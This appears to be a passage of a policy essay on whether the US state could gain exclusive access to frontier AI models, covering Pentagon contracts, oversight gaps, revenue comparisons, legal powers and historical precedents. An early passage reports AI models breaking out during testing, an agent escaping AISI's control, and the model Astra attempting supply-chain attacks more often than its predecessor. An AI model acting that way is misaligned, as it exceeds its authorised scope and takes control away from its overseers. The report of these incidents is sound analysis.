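In its 2025 contracts, the Pentagon justifies asking developers for risk forecasts by saying they have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and a clear view of what is coming next. This is somewhat reasonable, since a developer sees its models before any official does.

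Khlaaf objects that the companies have a conflict of interest. She also told The Intercept that the recent break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing cast doubt on whether the companies are fit to design safeguards. In her view, letting them decide which life-or-death risks matter is a "subversion of democratic processes".

The break-ins are good evidence that the companies misjudged their own models. They don't show that independent testers would have done better, since AISI lost control of an agent in much the same way. Her point about conflicts of interest is stronger, because a company can gain from forecasting dangers that make its product sound powerful and lose a contract by forecasting embarrassing mistakes.

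Astra is a rare case where we can compare a developer's account with an independent one. OpenAI reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But AISI found that Astra attempted supply-chain attacks more than four times as often as Sol.

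Both results can be true, because most programming tasks give a model little reason to attack anyone, while AISI's scenarios gave it a strong one. OpenAI didn't hide the problem, since its report on the model included results from an early version of AISI's test. But an official who relied on the company's summary would have expected Astra to be safer than Sol in every respect, including the one where AISI found it worse.

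The Pentagon should therefore keep asking for forecasts, but treat them as suggestions for what to test. It could also record each forecast and compare it with what the model did a year later. The forecasts are currently secret, so a company's reputation doesn't suffer when it exaggerates one danger and misses another.

### Congress, inspectors general and the courts

Members of Congress from both parties have asked for more openness. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House in June to let CAISI publish its research where possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers and American companies. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department in August why it had blocked the reports and requested an answer by 1 September. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote to Hegseth that month about the missing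 weapons-testing reports.

A letter from one or two members can't compel an answer. The Associated Press still described CAISI as having stopped publishing in November, so the requests had not worked by then. Congress as a whole has stronger tools, such as closed hearings, conditions on the Pentagon's budget or a law that requires publication.

Existing bills mostly address CAISI's size and legal status. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A broader draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million. More money would pay for more tests, but it wouldn't restore the lost feedback if the results stayed secret. Requiring at least a summary of each test to be published would probably help outsiders more than doubling the budget.

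The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, may be the most useful of these substitutes. It can demand records from agencies, and it usually publishes what it can. It tested four public chatbots without warning their makers, and it obtained the staffing figures for the Pentagon's test office. The GAO could audit a classified model and report how many serious errors users had recorded and whether anyone corrected them, without describing any operations.

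The Pentagon's inspector general could investigate particular failures. Anthropic can't establish whether Claude had any part in choosing the target in Minab, for example, but an inspector with access to classified records could. However, the law lets the defense secretary block an inquiry that would need sensitive operational plans or intelligence, although Congress must be told. The inspector general's independence is also in question, because President Trump dismissed the previous one in January 2025 along with more than a dozen counterparts at other agencies.

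Freedom-of-information requests produce only what agencies agree to release or what a court orders them to release. The Intercept had to sue to get the contract papers it requested, and officials blacked out many of them. The Air Force Research Laboratory released even less about a $109,490 contract with Ask Sage, a company that sells generative AI services to the military. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages* reports that the laboratory answered a reporter's request with page after page completely blacked out.

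These requests also cover only existing records, so a judge can't order an agency to release a log of its model's mistakes if it never kept one. Lawsuits between companies and the government can reveal more, because each side has to support its case. The public learned from Anthropic's suit that the company could not read Claude Gov's risk scores. But that disclosure resulted from a dispute, and a developer on good terms with the Pentagon has no reason to disclose such details in court.

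## Could a model go to the state and never to the public?

The state could have exclusive use of a secret function in a model that everyone uses, a custom version that a developer built for it, or an entire frontier model. Only custom versions are known to exist. Claude Gov and Defense Llama went only to national-security users, although both belong to model families that civilians use.

There is no public evidence that any model has a secret function known only to a few cleared people. The closest examples are the hacking abilities that Anthropic and OpenAI unlock for vetted users, but both companies announced these and offered them to businesses. The lack of evidence is only a weak sign that no secret function exists, because outsiders can't inspect a closed model for one.

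No developer is known to have given a whole frontier model to the state alone. Mythos Preview, which was never released to the public, also went to private companies.

### What would the state have to pay?

Each of the Pentagon's 2025 contracts has a ceiling of $200 million. OpenAI's contract now runs for two years, so it pays at most an average of $100 million a year, or $25 million a quarter. The table compares that quarterly figure with what three of the developers earned around the time they signed and in the third quarter of 2026.

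Anthropic's revenue was $787 million in the quarter before it signed (ANI, *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*, 2026) and $17 billion in the latest reported quarter (The National, *Anthropic reports $17bn in Q3 revenue before supersized IPO*, 2026). OpenAI's revenue in its latest quarter was $10 billion, almost three times that of the same quarter of 2025 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026), which implies about $3.4 billion a year earlier. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, whose AI revenue rose more than ninefold in a year (Sriram, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, 2026).

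| Developer | Revenue in the quarter nearest signing | $25 million as a share | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $25 million as a share | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $787 million | 3.2% | $16.95 billion | 0.15% | Stock-market filing; quarterly figures are normally unaudited |
| OpenAI | about $3.4 billion | 0.7% | $10 billion | 0.25% | Unaudited, from one unnamed person |
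| xAI, with SpaceX's other AI business | under $0.85 billion | over 2.9% | $7.6 billion | 0.33% | Company results; quarterly figures are normally unaudited |

The xAI row understates how much the contract matters to Grok, because most of SpaceX's AI revenue comes from renting computing capacity to other developers, including Anthropic and Google. Google's contract is an extreme case, worth at most 0.03% of the revenue of its parent, Alphabet, which was about $96 billion in the quarter before Google signed and has grown since.

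A year earlier the Pentagon would have been a much more important customer. Anthropic's 2024 revenue was $386 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), and $100 million would have been 26% of it.

These comparisons also use the contract ceiling rather than what the government has paid. In March, HigherGov still showed only about $2 million committed to OpenAI, an amount the company earned roughly every half hour in the third quarter. When Harris and Cho checked the federal spending database, the only Anthropic contract it listed was an $18,960 State Department award.

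Replacing all of Anthropic's sales at the third-quarter rate would cost the state about $68 billion a year, which is 680 times the contract's yearly ceiling. Replacing OpenAI's sales at the same quarter's rate would cost $40 billion a year. But the developer could keep selling its older models, so the state would only need to make up for the sales that the withheld model would have added.

If a new model would have brought in a quarter of Anthropic's revenue for six months, withholding it would cost the company about $8.5 billion in sales. Anthropic would save some of its computing costs, which were 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026 but include training as well as serving customers. A fair price would therefore be between $4 billion and $8.5 billion. The Pentagon, with an annual budget of about $1 trillion, could afford that if it made this a high enough priority, but it has never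 made a similar purchase from an AI developer.

The true cost could be higher because customers move to the best model. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September and then stalled, largely because of a weak debut for GPT-6.2, according to people quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. A developer that kept its best model from the public could see its sales stall in the same way.

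Developers have also made spending commitments that depend on rapid growth. Anthropic expects to incur about $447.5 billion of its commitments before the end of 2030, or more than $100 billion a year, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. No Pentagon contract of plausible size could cover either company's commitments.

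### What can the government order?

If the state won't pay, it might try to compel the developer. No US law clearly lets the government stop the sale of a privately funded model to Americans, though four powers could each partly restrict such sales.

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, is the most direct legal tool. Its best-established power lets the president put government orders ahead of everyone else's, and agencies use it regularly, including for software. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that applying this power to AI would give officials "the same product everyone else gets, just first". That would be government-first access, and the developer could still sell the model to the public.

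The Act also lets the president force companies to accept contracts and allocate goods between military and civilian users, as the government did with copper and aluminum in the Korean War. A government lawyer could argue that this includes reserving a model for the state. But presidents have barely used the allocation power since then, and no court has considered it for an AI model. Copper is also a poor comparison, because the army and the public can use copies of the same model at the same time. They do compete for the chips that run it, so an order reserving some of a developer's computing capacity would probably be easier to defend than one that kept the model from the public.

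An order to retrain a model would be harder still to justify, because a retrained model looks like a new product, and by default companies may reject compulsory orders for things they don't supply. Rozenshtein compares this to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which one judge refused. The FBI relied on a different and weaker law in those cases, so the government would have a better chance of compelling a company to retrain a model.

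Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act in February 2026, but the administration had apparently dropped the idea by the end of that week, according to Lawfare. The Act was due to expire in September, but CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reports that the president was still invoking it in October to spend $150 million on fuel production. Spending money is a much milder use of the Act than compelling a company, so that episode doesn't settle the questions about AI. Rozenshtein points out that a credible threat may be enough to make a company comply, since disobeying an order risks criminal penalties.

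Export controls can interrupt public access, as they did in June 2026, but they apply only to foreigners, so they can't reserve a model for the state. They also generally exempt published technology, so they are of little use once a model's weights are public. No court has ruled on their use against a commercial chatbot.

Patent secrecy orders last much longer. If the government believes publishing an invention would harm national security, it can withhold the patent and forbid the inventor to reveal the invention (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). Most of these orders cover inventions developed with government support. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* counts 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024. The government imposed 356 orders that year, up from 125 the year before, and rescinded 40.

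Some secrecy orders bind private inventors even though the government has no property interest in their work. The government issued 25 new orders of this kind in fiscal year 2023 and none in 2024. These orders seem to restrict private speech, but the Federation of American Scientists noted in an account of the 2007 figures that nobody had successfully challenged them in court. Protest can work, however. In 1978 the government imposed an order on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, and withdrew it within months after he and his university objected.

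AI developers can avoid these orders by not applying for a patent. They can keep a model's weights and training methods as trade secrets and sell access to the model without revealing either. An order could stop a developer from publishing a training technique, but it is unclear whether the order could also stop the developer from selling a chatbot that relies on the technique.

Classification is the strongest power where it applies. Under the executive order that governs it, officials can classify information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. That would cover a model trained on secret reports, and probably one that the government paid a company to train. It doesn't ordinarily cover a model that a company trained with its own money and data. The order is untested for a commercial model that the developer improved with some government money or data.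 The Pentagon's 2025 contracts paid for prototypes based on models the companies already had, so the government has a much better claim to the prototypes than to the original models.

### How long would an exclusive lead last?

A contract or an order binds one developer, while its rivals keep working. If that developer is five months ahead, the state has the capability to itself for about five months, and then it must persuade or pay the next developer as well. OpenAI caught up with Mythos Preview in less than five months. If paying one developer of Anthropic's size costs $8.5 billion for six months, paying four would cost $34 billion.

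Foreign developers are harder to include. Independent benchmarks put Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, close to the leading American models and ahead of them in some tests, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called this worrying and warned that the United States could lose its lead through too much bureaucracy. Withholding an American model mainly hurts American customers once anyone can download an equally capable one.

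Secrecy slows imitation somewhat, because developers can train a new model on an existing model's answers only if they can query it. A state could also keep a lead in a narrow skill that public benchmarks don't measure.

### GPS and public-key cryptography

The US military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites. From 1990 it deliberately added errors to the civilian signal, so civilian receivers were accurate only to within about 100 metres, while military receivers were far more accurate. The public could use the system, but the greater accuracy was reserved for the military, and this restriction was publicly known.

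The restriction had problems from the start. During the Gulf War of 1991 the Pentagon switched the errors off because it didn't have enough military receivers and troops were using civilian ones. Civilians also got around the restriction with ground stations at known positions, which measured the error in the signal and broadcast a correction. The US Coast Guard set up a network of these stations for ships, so the government was paying both to add the errors and to correct them.

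President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000, and civilian accuracy improved about tenfold. By then the military could deny the signal in a particular region instead of degrading it worldwide. In 2007 the government decided to leave the feature out of its next generation of satellites. The military's exclusive access to the accurate signal lasted only ten years even though one organisation controlled every satellite, and no government has that much control over AI.

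Public-key cryptography is the better precedent for keeping a whole discovery secret. It lets two people communicate privately over an open line without first exchanging a secret key. James Ellis at Britain's GCHQ worked out in 1970 that this was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974.

Outside researchers knew nothing of this. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea and a method like Williamson's. A year later, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same method as Cocks, and it later protected much of internet commerce. GCHQ's lead lasted two to six years, depending on which discovery one counts, and the agency apparently made little practical use of it. GCHQ did not admit until 1997 that it had been first.

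Three people at GCHQ worked out the essentials of public-key cryptography on paper, and for more than 20 years the public record was wrong about who discovered it. The public record could also be wrong about AI today, but a frontier model is much harder to hide because it needs enormous data centres and a large staff, some of whom leave for rivals.

### Why exclusive access might grow

Everything above assumes that a developer wants to sell its best model, but it might prefer to keep the model for its own research. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). If a future model could do most of the work of designing its successor, serving customers would take chips away from that research, and any customer might be a rival using the model to catch up.

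A rough calculation shows that this is plausible. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% between the second and third quarters, or about 14% a month. Suppose that better models caused all of that growth, and that keeping a new model in-house brought later ones forward by two months. Monthly revenue of about $5.7 billion would then be about $1.7 billion higher, which adds up to about $10 billion over six months. That is more than the $8.5 billion in lost sales from the earlier example.

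In that case the state wouldn't have to pay for exclusivity, because the developer would already have decided not to sell. Officials would only have to ask for access, and they can make that request hard to refuse. The NSA has a key role in the government's testing programme and, as Nextgov/FCW reported, wants access to every model. A developer with a powerful unreleased model would therefore have good reason to stay on friendly terms with the agency.

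The GPT-5.6 episode also showed that officials can limit a release without establishing much danger. OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's risk threshold, but acknowledged that it could pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools (Associated Press' *OpenAI limits its newest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026)). Every new model will have this kind of uncertainty. Because the government's framework is still secret, outsiders would struggle to notice if a short delay became a long one.

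### Why it might stay partial and brief

A developer can both use a model and sell it, as Anthropic does with Claude, and its customers pay for the chips that its researchers use. Keeping a model in-house makes sense only if computing power is so scarce, or the research advantage so large, that the lost income doesn't matter. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, so they would need to be very confident to give up sales now for a better model later. The weak point in my arithmetic is its assumption about growth, because some of Anthropic's growth came from new customers discovering products that already existed.

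Publicly traded companies would also find it hard to hide a decision to withhold a model from the public. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and OpenAI may follow in 2027, so investors will ask why a company that trains better models isn't selling them. Defense contractors keep classified work secret, but their total revenue still includes the money from it.

Restrictions have been short so far. GPT-5.6 reached the public after 13 days, and Fable 5 returned after 18. Developers have resisted even these short restrictions. According to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, Sam Altman called extensive safety testing reasonable but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". A White House official told CNBC that the companies still decide when and how widely to release their models, according to Reporter.gr.

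Present evidence suggests that a whole model is more likely to reach the public eventually than to stay only with the state. But a custom version trained on secrets can stay with the state indefinitely while the public uses related versions. The most serious challenge is the argument from in-house research, but it implies that the developer will keep its best model and the state will get only as much access as it can negotiate.

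### What would make it last?

Exclusive state access to a whole frontier model would last only if no rival offered the public an equally capable one. Something would also have to replace the revenue the developer lost by not selling to the public, outweigh that loss, or make such sales illegal.

| Condition | Position in early December 2026 | Where a change would show |
|---|---|---|
| No public model, American or foreign, matches the withheld one | Rivals have caught up within months | Independent benchmarks, if testers can publish results for the withheld model |
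| The state pays one developer billions of dollars a year | OpenAI's public record shows about $2 million committed | Federal award records and company accounts |
| A developer uses a clearly better model in-house for over a year without selling it | No known case | Company reports on internal use, compared with the models on sale |
| The government pays for the training of a frontier model and classifies it | No known case | Budget documents and large computing contracts |
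| Congress or a court allows the government to bar sales to Americans | Neither has done so | Statutes and published rulings |

A secret programme could meet some of these conditions without appearing in the records. It would have trouble hiding the first, because the state cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing an equally capable model.
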